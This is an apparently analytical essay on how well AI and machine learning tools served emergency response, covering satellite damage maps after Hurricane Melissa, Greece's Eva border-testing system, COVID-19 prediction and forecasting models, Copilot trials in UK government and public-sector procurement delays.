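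The disaster agency added to the confusion at a later briefing by announcing that 146,000 buildings had major to severe damage and "another 191,000" had minor to severe damage (Barrett, 2025, *About 146,000 buildings sustained major damage from Hurricane Melissa*). ICEYE gives 191,000 as the total, so that figure probably includes the 146,000, and adding the two to get 337,000 would count those buildings twice.

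The agency's director also said the radar analysis had an "88 per cent rate of confidence", which Barrett's article doesn't define. If this means that 88% of the 960,000 buildings had the right label, about 115,000 had the wrong one. That is not far below the 146,000 buildings in the worst group.

### What the inspectors found

Assessors from Jamaica's labour ministry visited homes, photographed each one, recorded its GPS position and put it in one of five tiers, from no damage to destroyed (Jamaica Observer, 2025). By 30 January 2026 they had assessed 86,616 households, grading 14,130 homes as destroyed, 31,557 as having major damage and 31,294 as having minor damage, according to *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026). The rest had little or no damage.

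The two worst tiers add up to 45,687 homes, less than a third of the 146,000 buildings in the radar estimate. Some of this gap arose because the ministry had not finished its assessments. It had recorded 118,365 by September, according to The Gleaner's *Holness announces additional $9.65 billion for ROOFS programme* (2026). If the January proportions held, about 62,000 of those homes would be in the two worst tiers. The radar estimate also covers shops, schools and sheds, while the ministry counted households. How much of the remaining gap is error cannot be determined from these totals alone. Engineers could find out by matching the ministry's GPS positions and photographs to the buildings on the satellite maps. Those records would also make better training data than another set of damage grades assigned from overhead images.

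The ground count also placed the worst housing damage in a different parish. The World Bank's model estimated the most residential damage in St Elizabeth, at US$997 million, compared with US$691 million in neighbouring Westmoreland. Bello and colleagues, who drew on the household assessments, reported much more damage in Westmoreland, where assessors had found 6,421 destroyed homes, compared with 2,394 in St Elizabeth. One likely reason is that more than half of Westmoreland's homes have wooden walls and metal roofs, while about four-fifths of St Elizabeth's have concrete or block walls. The assessors had not finished, so the difference might have narrowed later. Still, the World Bank chose to present its results by parish because it trusted them more at that level, and a government that used its ranking to allocate building materials could have sent too few to Westmoreland.

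### Did faster maps change decisions?

The maps arrived sooner than the inspectors' results. Alicia Edwards, who heads Jamaica's spatial data office, told ICEYE that the country had never before been able to send such data to its international partners within a week of a hurricane. UN Global Pulse says the UN Development Programme used the UN tool's maps to estimate how much debris there was and where, in days instead of weeks. The estimate was 4.8 million tonnes, and the prime minister referred to the analysis in a briefing to parliament.

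Several groups say they acted on the maps. Team Rubicon, an American relief organisation, used ICEYE's images when evaluating hospitals as possible sites for field clinics. Samaritan's Purse, a Christian charity, says the data helped it reach isolated communities faster. The disaster agency said it was using the radar results to prioritise shelters and material support. Jamaica's spatial data office also shared satellite maps from NASA (2025) of possible power cuts and crop damage with electric utilities and the forestry department, though these weren't counts of damaged buildings.

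These accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the maps helped. Most come from the tools' developers or from users quoted on a supplier's website. None compares the response with what would have happened without the maps, or gives a number for aid redirected or lives saved. The maps are most likely to have helped in the first weeks, when assessors could not reach some places. Three weeks after the storm, the disaster agency still listed at least 29 communities as cut off.

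The satellite maps had little direct effect on families waiting to rebuild. The Office of the Prime Minister announced that only homes with an official assessment could receive a repair grant. Grants ranged from J$75,000 (about US$470) for minor damage to J$500,000 for the worst damage, according to The Gleaner (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the homes assessed by January were graded as having minor or major damage, the grades on which satellite and drone analysts disagreed most in the study by Manzini and colleagues.

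Ordinary software probably did more than AI to speed up the grants. After Hurricane Beryl in 2024, assessors using paper forms completed fewer than 20,000 assessments in six to eight months. After Melissa, they used an electronic form that uploaded photographs and locations automatically, and completed about 50,000 in under two months. The labour minister credited the new form, although the ministry had also deployed more assessors. Radio Jamaica News' *Labour Ministry to speed up damage assessment for hurricane-affected households* reports that the ministry later planned to send 600 assessors into the six worst-hit parishes for a week, with 117,000 assessments still to do.

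Money then ran short, and a year after the storm just over half of roughly 115,000 assessed households had received a grant, according to The Gleaner's *Gov’t to pump another $2b into ROOFS programme* (2026). Prime Minister Andrew Holness said that spending the full J$20 billion at once could have left schools or health centres unrepaired.

Replacing visits with images would save more time, but mistakes can be expensive. Manzini and colleagues cite a National Academies study of Lake Charles, Louisiana, where people misread drone pictures after Hurricane Laura and the authorities demolished houses that owners could have repaired. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. A more cautious government could make a first payment when a satellite map shows a home as destroyed, then send an inspector before deciding on the rest of the grant or a demolition.

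## Did machine learning help governments manage COVID-19?

Programs that scan news reports for signs of disease, such as HealthMap and BlueDot, flagged a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019, at about the same time as alert services run by people. Governments then had to decide whom to test, which patients needed the most care and how many hospital beds to prepare. Researchers built machine learning tools for each of these decisions, and the results varied widely.

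### Choosing whom to test at the Greek border

Greece wanted tourists back in the summer of 2020, but it could test only about one arrival in six. It relied on PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, and getting new PCR equipment would have taken three to six months. The government first planned to test arrivals at random, but instead used a system called Eva to choose whom to test. Eva ran at all 40 of the country's points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. It used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by learning from the results of earlier ones. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes and evaluates the system.

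Each household filled in an online form at least 24 hours before arriving. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country. If recent tests suggested that one region was riskier than the rest of its country, Eva treated travellers from that region as a separate type. The form also asked for age and sex but left out details such as occupation to protect privacy, so Eva needed much less personal data than many contact-tracing and health-code apps.

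Eva then estimated prevalence, the share of people infected, for each type from the latest 14 days of test results. This was difficult because only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected and some countries sent very few people. One positive result in 20 tests suggests a prevalence of 5%, but it may just be bad luck. Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls estimates based on few tests towards the average for all types. A simple version of the calculation is:

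Estimated prevalence = (positive tests + prior positives) ÷ (tests + prior tests)

The "prior" numbers describe a typical type, based on the results from all types. Suppose they are 2 positives in 1,000 tests. A country with 1 positive in 20 tests gets an estimate of 3 ÷ 1,020, or 0.3%. A country with 20 positives in 2,000 tests gets 22 ÷ 3,000, or 0.7%. The second country ranks as riskier, even though its raw rate is 1% and the first country's is 5%, because it has 100 times as many tests.

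Each night Eva divided the next day's tests among types of traveller, within each port's capacity, to find as many infected travellers as possible over the whole season. If it had tested only the types with the highest estimated prevalence, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a new outbreak among them. It therefore kept some tests for types whose prevalence was uncertain, which computer scientists call exploration. Eva ranked types by a score that rose with both estimated prevalence and uncertainty, and it accounted for tests still at the laboratory to avoid collecting the same information twice.

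Border staff swabbed the selected travellers, who isolated until their results came back one or two days later. The results went into the next set of estimates. To save capacity, laboratories tested mixed samples from five people and retested each person individually only if the mixture was positive. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about 99% of mixtures are negative, so this method needs about 0.21 laboratory tests per traveller.

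### How much difference Eva made

The table shows how many infected travellers Eva found for each one that another policy would have found with the same number of tests. The last three policies test travellers in proportion to a published statistic for their country of origin, similar to rules the European Union was proposing at the time.

| Alternative policy | August–September | October |
|---|---:|---:|
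| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Based on cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Based on deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Based on share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The advantage shrank in October because fewer tourists came and Greece could test about 31% of them, up from 18%. Targeting matters less when a larger share of tourists can be tested, and it would make no difference if all of them could be.

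Greece never ran the alternative policies, so Bastani and colleagues estimated what those policies would have found by reweighting Eva's results. For example, if Eva tested 40% of arrivals from a country and random testing would have covered 20%, each infected traveller Eva found from there counts as half a case for random testing. This method is sound when the chance of testing each traveller is known, and Eva's exploration helped by providing results for travellers who seemed low-risk. The estimates are still imprecise, since moving the random-testing result by one standard deviation in either direction means Eva found between about 1.6 and 2.2 times as many cases as random testing would have.

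Eva also looks better when compared with random testing than with policies based on country statistics. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta themselves call random testing "a weak benchmark" in a later chapter, *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. The country-based policies are more realistic but still fairly crude, since each uses only one statistic.

To test whether public statistics could have worked if used better, the researchers trained models on them to predict which countries' travellers had a prevalence above 0.5%. They scored each model by how often it would rank a high-risk country above a low-risk one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Models using cases, deaths and testing data scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding a separate adjustment for each country raised this to 0.62. Part of the poor performance may come from errors in the "true" prevalence, which was Eva's own estimate.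 But public statistics are also likely to be poor predictors, because they typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers, and tourists may be younger, richer and more willing to take risks than the people a country tests at home.

Officials also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before leaving home. They made these decisions themselves because the rule cut travel from a country by about 39% and they wanted to weigh other factors. The researchers estimate that Eva's early warnings kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught at the border.

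It's much less clear how far Eva slowed the epidemic. Testing 17% of arrivals at random should find about 17% of the infected ones. Eva did better, but probably found only about a third. The study counts the infected travellers found but doesn't estimate how many infections this prevented inside Greece, and the country went back into lockdown when the tourist season ended. Eva's designers also evaluated it themselves, although they published their code and aggregated data so that others could check the results.

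### Models that read scans and patient records

Doctors hoped that software could recognise COVID-19 on a chest scan while tests were scarce, or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Researchers produced such models very quickly. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) tracked them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a "living" review updated as new studies appeared. The final update covered 731 new models or tests of existing ones, of which 125 were for diagnosis and 606 were for predicting a patient's or healthy person's future risk.

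By then swab tests were widely available, so the reviewers focused on prognosis. They judged 545 of the 606 entries to be at high risk of bias, which means the reported accuracy was probably misleading. The risk was unclear for 32 and low for only 29. About two-thirds of the 606 had too few patients, and more than half had inadequate performance tests.

Even in the better studies, models were less accurate when researchers tested them on patients from elsewhere. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 in the studies that introduced them. They scored between 0.56 and 0.78 on outside patients, so a hospital that relied on the original scores would have overestimated how well a model would work for its own patients.

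Models that read medical images did worse. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) screened 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and examined 62 in detail. They concluded that none of the models was fit for potential clinical use.

Many of the problems came from the images. Some developers took their COVID-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from a public collection of children aged one to five. A model trained on these can score well by learning to tell adults from children, then fail in a ward where every patient is an adult. Developers also used public collections assembled from several older ones, which Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The same patient's scan could then appear in both the training data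 and the test data, in which case the model was partly tested on scans it had already seen. Few teams tested their models on patients from another hospital, which could have exposed both mistakes.

A few prognostic models did prove useful. QCovid, which the living review rated well, estimates a person's risk of dying or going to hospital with COVID-19 from factors such as age, ethnicity and existing illnesses. Its developers used conventional statistics instead of a neural network, and drew on the family-doctor records of millions of people in England. In February 2021, England's health authorities used QCovid to add up to 1.7 million people to the list of those advised to stay at home for their own protection, and to offer many of them earlier vaccination. Unlike most of the imaging models, QCovid was based on a large, representative set of records, and the health service could write to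 the people it identified.

### How the American forecast hubs work

Governments also needed to know how many patients would arrive in the coming weeks. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts from teams at universities, companies and public agencies. Its forecasting centre coordinates the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combines the teams' predictions of hospital admissions and emergency visits, according to the CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*.

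In the COVID-19 hub, teams forecast admissions each week for 52 states and territories, covering the current week and the next three. They submit 23 points from a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. The hub can then check whether a team was accurate and whether it was honest about its uncertainty, using the Weighted Interval Score (WIS). The WIS builds on a simpler score for each interval in a forecast:

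Interval score = width of interval + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the share of outcomes that the interval should miss, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Suppose a state has 150 admissions. A team whose 90% interval was 80 to 120 scores 40 + 20 × 30, or 640. A team whose interval was 60 to 160 scores 100, the width of its interval, because the outcome fell inside. Lower scores are better, so this method penalizes vague forecasts, but it penalizes confident wrong ones much more. The WIS is a weighted average of these interval scores and the error of the team's middle estimate.

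The hub then combines the teams' forecasts into an ensemble. The flu hub's ensemble takes the median of the teams' values at each point in the range (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*). If five teams' middle estimates are 90, 100, 105, 110 and 400, the ensemble's is 105, so the extreme estimate does not distort the result.

Ensembles have a good record, but many individual models do poorly. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type of model was consistently the best and that the official ensemble ranked among the top performers. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second.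 A health department that chose a single model in advance could easily have done worse than the baseline.

Forecasts are most valuable just before a wave rises or falls, but COVID-19 case forecasts did worst when case numbers were changing quickly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts. Most models beat the baseline overall. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, however, intervals that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time contained it less than half the time.

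Taking the median of several teams' forecasts may be one reason ensembles miss peaks. If four teams expect a rise to continue and the fifth correctly predicts a peak, the median stays close to the other four forecasts. A model that follows the recent trend will also be right in most weeks but wrong in the few when the trend changes, which matter most for planning.

Lemaitre and Lessler's Influpaint forecasts flu by adapting the kind of AI that generates pictures. It treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and fills in the weeks that haven't happened yet. Because it produces hundreds of complete seasons, it can show that hospital admissions might either surge or fall, where other models often give a single range in between. In tests on past seasons, its forecasts often began to fall near a peak.

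Its live results were less steady. It ranked 24th of 27 models by average WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. Even in 2024–25 it was badly overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the outcome only 53% of the time. The official ensemble was less overconfident that season, with 76% of outcomes inside its 90% intervals for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. A hospital that prepared for the top of either model's 90% interval would have run short more often than it expected.

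Another group used Google searches and health data to predict when outbreaks would begin and peak. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks using transfer learning* reports that, in live use across all 50 states in 2024–25, the system detected 98% of outbreak onsets and 97% of peaks. This recall is impressive, but a health department would also need to know the system's precision, meaning the share of its warnings that were correct.

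### Programs that write forecasting programs

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that automates the building of forecasting models. An LLM writes a forecasting program, runs it on past data and receives a score. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far, and the LLM tries to improve it. ERA usually picks high-scoring programs but sometimes returns to neglected ones, for much the same reason that Eva tested travellers from seemingly safe countries. A single search could produce 2,000 programs.

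The researchers also gave the LLM descriptions of existing forecasting methods and asked it to combine them. Over three weeks in April 2025, 14 of the resulting strategies scored better than the official COVID-19 ensemble. Ten of these combined two existing models, often one that followed historical averages and one that responded to recent trends.

The test covered only three weeks, and the team had tried more than 30 strategies, so a few could have done well by luck. The researchers also ran it after the events, using admissions figures as they stood on 1 May 2025.

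In a longer test covering the whole 2024–25 season, Google's system chose a new model for each period using the previous six weeks, and its average WIS was 11% better than the ensemble's (25.9 against 29.1). But hospitals often correct their figures weeks later. Teams in the hub had to forecast from the first, unreliable figures, while Google's system could use the corrected ones. Aygün and colleagues disclosed that they had ignored this difference.

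Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much Google's system gained from using revised data in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. Where hospitals later changed the latest figure by no more than 1%, Google's system and the ensemble scored equally well. Where the figure changed by more than a quarter, Google's scores were 31% better. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts, each for one state in one week, accounted for a fifth of the total advantage. Weeks with large corrections may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, which could give a better model a larger lead. Still, the charts show that inaccurate early data, which Google's system didn't have to use, led the ensemble astray, and Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the gain came from this. They did not retest the 14 strategies, which used the same data as Google's system and may have had a similar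 advantage.

Google then avoided this problem by submitting forecasts to the hubs in real time. Its system covered flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another common respiratory virus, in the 2025–26 season. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that an ensemble of the system's AI-written models consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three. Bracher and Funk, who had found the flaw in the earlier study, call the live performance convincing. They note that Google had changed the method substantially by then, so the live success doesn't show that the earlier result was sound.

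Google Research (2026) discloses in *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* that Nicholas Reich, a co-author of the study, runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 and is a consultant on the project. This conflict of interest is limited because the teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known and anyone can score them afterwards.

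CDC was using Google's forecasts by February 2026. CDC (2026) showed them in the state flu charts it published that month, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* explains that these charts contain only forecasts that are part of the official ensemble. The AI system was therefore contributing to the ensemble it was being compared with. Combining it with other models is probably the best way to use it, since a model that ranks high one year may not do so the next.

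The greater benefit may be saved labour. Expert teams usually build and maintain each model by hand, which makes it expensive to forecast a new disease or a small area. Martinson and colleagues report that their system performed well on RSV, for which there was little past data. However, RSV returns every winter and doctors know it well. A new virus would give the system much less to learn from, and the search can't score programs until some outcomes are known.

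### Asking a language model for the forecast

An LLM can also produce the forecast itself, without writing a program. This approach is attractive because LLMs can use information that is hard to turn into numbers, such as a new policy or a description of a variant. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du et al., 2025) introduced one such system, PandemicLLM. It outperformed existing models on 19 months of US COVID-19 data, but the test was retrospective.

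Tests from 2026 are less encouraging. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) tested how well an LLM could predict the next week's COVID-19 hospital figure for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties from the previous eight weeks of data. The LLM followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple methods, such as repeating the latest figure. Feeding the LLM's predictions of related measures, such as ventilator use, into a conventional statistical model made that model's forecasts more stable in several settings, though simpler methods sometimes still did better.

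Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 AI models' forecasts of regional flu data one to four weeks ahead. The best was a combination of several "foundation models", which learn general patterns from large collections of data before seeing the flu figures. Jafari and colleagues developed this combination themselves, so an independent test would be useful. Forecasters based on LLMs did worse than models designed for numbers. They suggest this is because turning numbers into something like words loses information about how steeply cases are rising, which matters a great deal in an epidemic. Together with Google's results, this suggests that LLMs are currently more useful for writing forecasting programs than for making forecasts directly.

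### From a good prediction to a useful one

A forecast can have a low error and still be of little use to an official. Makkuni and Joshi point out that repeating last week's figure is often among the most accurate methods, yet it can never warn a hospital that a surge is coming. Tests of forecasting systems measure how accurate the forecasts are, but evidence that a hospital opened a ward or called in nurses earlier because of a forecast is much harder to find. The hubs do give forecasters quick, public feedback, which helps explain why the models improved and why outsiders could catch Google's error.

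Eva had equally quick feedback, and its output led to a specific action within a day, when a nurse at the border swabbed the travellers it had selected. The imaging models usually had neither advantage. Their developers rarely saw how the programs performed on patients at other hospitals, and doctors had a better way to diagnose the disease once swab tests became plentiful.

The Greek government also supplied staff and laboratories. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* lists 120 teams of doctors and nurses, 200 firefighters and police officers and 32 laboratories, which together handled about 5,400 tests a day. Eva's designers, who met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week, chose fairly simple statistical methods so that officials could see why the system was allocating tests to travellers who seemed safe. A more complicated model might have found a few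 more cases, but officials who did not understand it could have overruled it or switched it off.

The forecasts also depend on public institutions to get hospitals to report admissions promptly. During the pandemic, the US government did this partly through a data platform called HHS Protect. Cuts at health agencies could make those reports slower or less complete. AI can't fully make up for that, since even the official ensemble's forecasts were badly wrong when the latest figures were wrong.

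Greece began using Eva in August 2020, months after its first wave, and England began using QCovid for its shielding list almost a year into the pandemic. Much of that time went into gathering data and making practical arrangements. A government that wants such tools in the first weeks of the next pandemic would need to have traveller forms, laboratory contracts, legal permissions and staff who have practised with the tools ready beforehand.

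## Can AI make an emergency bureaucracy faster?

Much of the work in a disaster is office work. Families apply for aid, agencies buy supplies and software, officials issue permits to rebuild, and staff in emergency operations centres write situation reports, which tell other agencies what has happened and what people need. Most of this is reading and writing, so LLMs could plausibly speed it up.

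How much time AI saves depends on why a task is slow. Suppose a family's repair permit needs two hours of work but takes 40 days because three managers have to sign it. Software that halved the work would get the family its permit an hour sooner.

The gain can be much larger when the delay comes from overloaded staff. Suppose a relief office receives 1,000 claims a day and can process 800, so its backlog grows by 200 a day. If AI cut the time per claim by 10%, the office could process about 889, and the backlog would grow little more than half as fast. A 20% cut would stop it growing. (These numbers are invented.)

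### How much time an assistant saves

The UK government has run several trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In the largest, 20,000 staff at 12 public bodies used it for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. That average comes from 7,115 users who estimated their own savings, and the trial had no comparison group.

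*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) gives a better estimate. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of Britain's benefits system, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence, then adjusted for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This figure is still based on self-reports, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for enthusiastic staff being more likely to get a licence.

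Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a working day. In the imaginary relief office, saving that much time would raise capacity from 800 claims a day to about 835, and the backlog would still grow by about 165 a day. This estimate assumes that claims staff would save as much time as head-office staff. The trial excluded frontline workers, such as those in Jobcentres, whose jobs are more like those in a relief office.

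The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at which tasks got faster. The department asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and about a third did. If someone discarded Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time spent as a loss. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but scheduling took longer with Copilot than without it.

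The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do the same kinds of task, and scored their work out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

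With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this pattern, and newer models may do better with spreadsheets. But the pattern would matter in an emergency, because a situation report needs a good summary and correct figures for shelter beds, casualties and supplies. A report with the wrong number of beds could send people to a full shelter.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time staff saved with Copilot made them more productive, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users spent the saved time on policy work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch. During a disaster, staff would probably spend more of it on the response.

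Counting finished cases avoids relying on self-reported time. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes two Brazilian government offices that gave their staff structured AI training. Average processing time fell from 17.9 days to 14.7 in one and from 34 days to 17 in the other, with the same teams. These are large improvements, but there was no comparison office, so other changes that year may have contributed.

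The Brazilian study also argues that quality did not suffer, because the amount of documentation per case stayed level in one office and grew in the other. This is weak evidence because an LLM can easily produce extra pages, which may only give the next official more to read.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has a better measure of quality. Experts graded work by consultants, data analysts and managers. AI assistance raised the grades by 18% and made the work faster. However, none of the tasks came from an emergency office. The researchers also excluded work that received a grade of zero, so the results don't show whether AI made complete failures more or less common, which an agency drafting evacuation instructions would want to know.

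### Rules that harden on the way down

Pahlka blames slow government mainly on accumulated rules and how agencies apply them, and less on the people who work there. For example, the American law on federal information security gives software teams a list of about 300 security measures, and they are supposed to choose the ones that suit their project.

The team then needs approval from several layers of managers, most of whom lack the expertise to judge its choices. Managers may be blamed if hackers get in after they accepted a shorter list, but not if they insisted on all 300 measures. Teams therefore routinely have to implement every measure, which can add months or years and leaves less time for the testing that would make the software more secure. Flexible guidance becomes stricter at each level, a process Pahlka calls the "cascade of rigidity".

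California's unemployment office shows how this kind of government performs in a crisis. Pahlka worked there in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had caused a surge in claims. None of the office's roughly 5,000 employees understood how its computer systems worked as a whole, and it had already spent eleven years trying to buy a new system. A governor can suspend purchasing rules in an emergency, but that can't make up for years of earlier delay.

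These examples come mostly from Pahlka's own experience of American government. They show that rules can cause very long delays, but not how much of the total delay comes from rules. Some rules that slow the work also protect people. For example, an office that pays claims without checking them may pay criminals.

If Pahlka is right, AI could help by finding rules that officials can drop. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests tools that flag contradictory regulations and check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones. A similar tool could show officials that a supposed requirement is optional. For example, Pahlka says many officials wrongly believe the law forbids experts from screening job applicants in their own field.

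But AI could also make the cascade worse. If software can draft a plan covering all 300 security measures in an afternoon, managers have less reason to accept a shorter one. Reviewers could use AI to generate long lists of questions, and applicants could use it to answer them. The permit might still take 40 days, even though everyone writes faster. And even if an LLM explains the law correctly, the manager will still take the blame if something goes wrong.

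### How FEMA replaced its crisis software

FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, estimated in a December 2025 document that rebuilding parts of its ageing crisis-management system would cost $16 million to $25 million and take two to three years (Daftari, 2026, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*). FEMA chose instead to move the system to a cloud service run by Juvare, which sells emergency-management software.

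This was probably a sensible way to avoid a rebuild that would have lasted through at least two hurricane seasons. It also means FEMA relies on an outside company for a system it needs in every major disaster.

Buying a hosted platform can also be an easy way to get AI. Jensen and colleagues found that suppliers are rapidly adding AI features to products that emergency managers already use. Juvare, for instance, sells an assistant that answers questions about an incident and drafts briefings. An agency that already has the platform may be able to add such a tool without starting a new multi-year purchase.

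Staff can also start using AI without waiting for a large government programme, as *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) points out. This avoids some of the delay that Pahlka describes, but a caseworker who pastes a survivor's medical details into an outside chatbot may break the law. For this reason, many agencies restrict what staff can enter.

### Small offices and shared cases

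The emergency offices that most need AI's help with paperwork are often the least able to get it. Many small American offices have one full-time employee or none. Jensen and colleagues conclude, largely from a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, that most state and local offices are still at the earliest stages of adopting AI. AI was the hardest to get of the eight technologies in the survey. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access to it as those serving fewer than 50,000, and only 3% of state offices provided it to local or tribal ones. Access may have improved since then.

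The main obstacles were a lack of money and staff expertise, and the market makes both harder to overcome. One in five of the products the RAND team identified needs another product to work. Most suppliers don't publish prices, and the researchers could not compile reliable cost figures despite substantial effort. An emergency manager working alone is unlikely to do better. Many products also need a constant internet connection, which a disaster may cut.

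The products don't match the work very well either. Emergency managers spend most of their time on preparedness, but most of the products are for response. More than three-quarters of the response products help track what is happening or coordinate an incident. Most of the tracking products supply a single stream of information, such as weather or satellite images, so someone still has to combine the streams.

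Coordination between organisations is a bigger gap. A family that loses its home may need help from FEMA, the Small Business Administration (which lends to disaster survivors), a state programme and several charities. Most case-management software records only one organisation's dealings with a family, so the family may have to give the same information to each. The RAND team found only one product that helps organisations managing volunteers and donations coordinate with each other.

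Better writing tools may do little to close this gap. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a large study by Dillon and colleagues in which regular users of an AI assistant spent 31% less time on email each week, but their time in meetings did not change significantly over six months. An employee can use AI to answer email without anyone else's agreement, but to share case files, agencies must agree on privacy, data formats and who is responsible for mistakes, which software can't settle for them.

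Some crisis platforms already include assistants that write situation reports from an emergency operations centre's logs, but Jensen and colleagues describe the suitability of LLMs for emergency work as "not yet known". Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an official of the International Association of Emergency Managers, told Daftari that suppliers' demonstrations often use clean data and controlled scenarios. A fairer test would give two teams the same messy exercise, let one use the assistant, and compare their errors and how long they took to reach decisions.

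### The cost of waiting

Forethought argues that waiting for better tools is dangerous, because companies are adopting AI faster than the US government and the gap is likely to widen. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and the government always uses systems that are two years old. When companies' systems have a capability of 8, the government's are at 2. A year later the figures are 16 and 4, so the gap has doubled even though the government is still two years behind.

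Forethought worries that a government this far behind could fail to respond to fast-moving threats, including pandemics and great-power war. It also expects that a slow government would eventually rush to adopt AI, probably after a visible failure, with little time for testing or staff training. Pahlka shares the concern about falling behind, and both want more technical expertise inside government.

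The British trials offer some support for introducing AI before an emergency. The Government Digital Service found that professions and departments less familiar with AI and less confident using it saved less time. If lack of practice is the reason, staff who first use the tool during an emergency will save the least time. But those professions may also do work that suits Copilot less well, such as policy advice that depends on nuance.

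Forethought recognises that early adoption is also risky, because agencies could put unreliable systems into sensitive work or let suppliers influence decisions that officials should make. Its case for speed is mostly a forecast about more advanced AI, so a 19-minute saving on office work neither confirms nor refutes it.

More recent figures suggest that US agencies are starting AI projects quickly but are slow to put them into full operation. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 uses of AI that agencies reported for 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase. Among the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not yet begun operating.

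Pahlka predicted in 2024 that safeguards on AI would work as "barricades", and the many unfinished projects fit that prediction. Brookings also blames slow purchasing, a risk-averse culture and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money is available. But more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the risk information that the government requires. Agencies may have done the checks without reporting them. If they skipped the checks, the rules delayed some projects while others went ahead without the safeguards.

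## Does AI protect emergency money or help people steal it?

Checking every relief claim before paying it delays help for honest families, but paying immediately means some money goes to thieves. During the pandemic, Britain and the United States often chose speed. The chair of the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the government had acted "at pace" to deliver equipment, protect jobs and sustain the economy. A U.S. House subcommittee heard in March 2025 that American agencies have an incentive to pay quickly and work out the problems later. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments in Pandemic Assistance Programs* lists a lack of effective checks before payment among the most widespread weaknesses.

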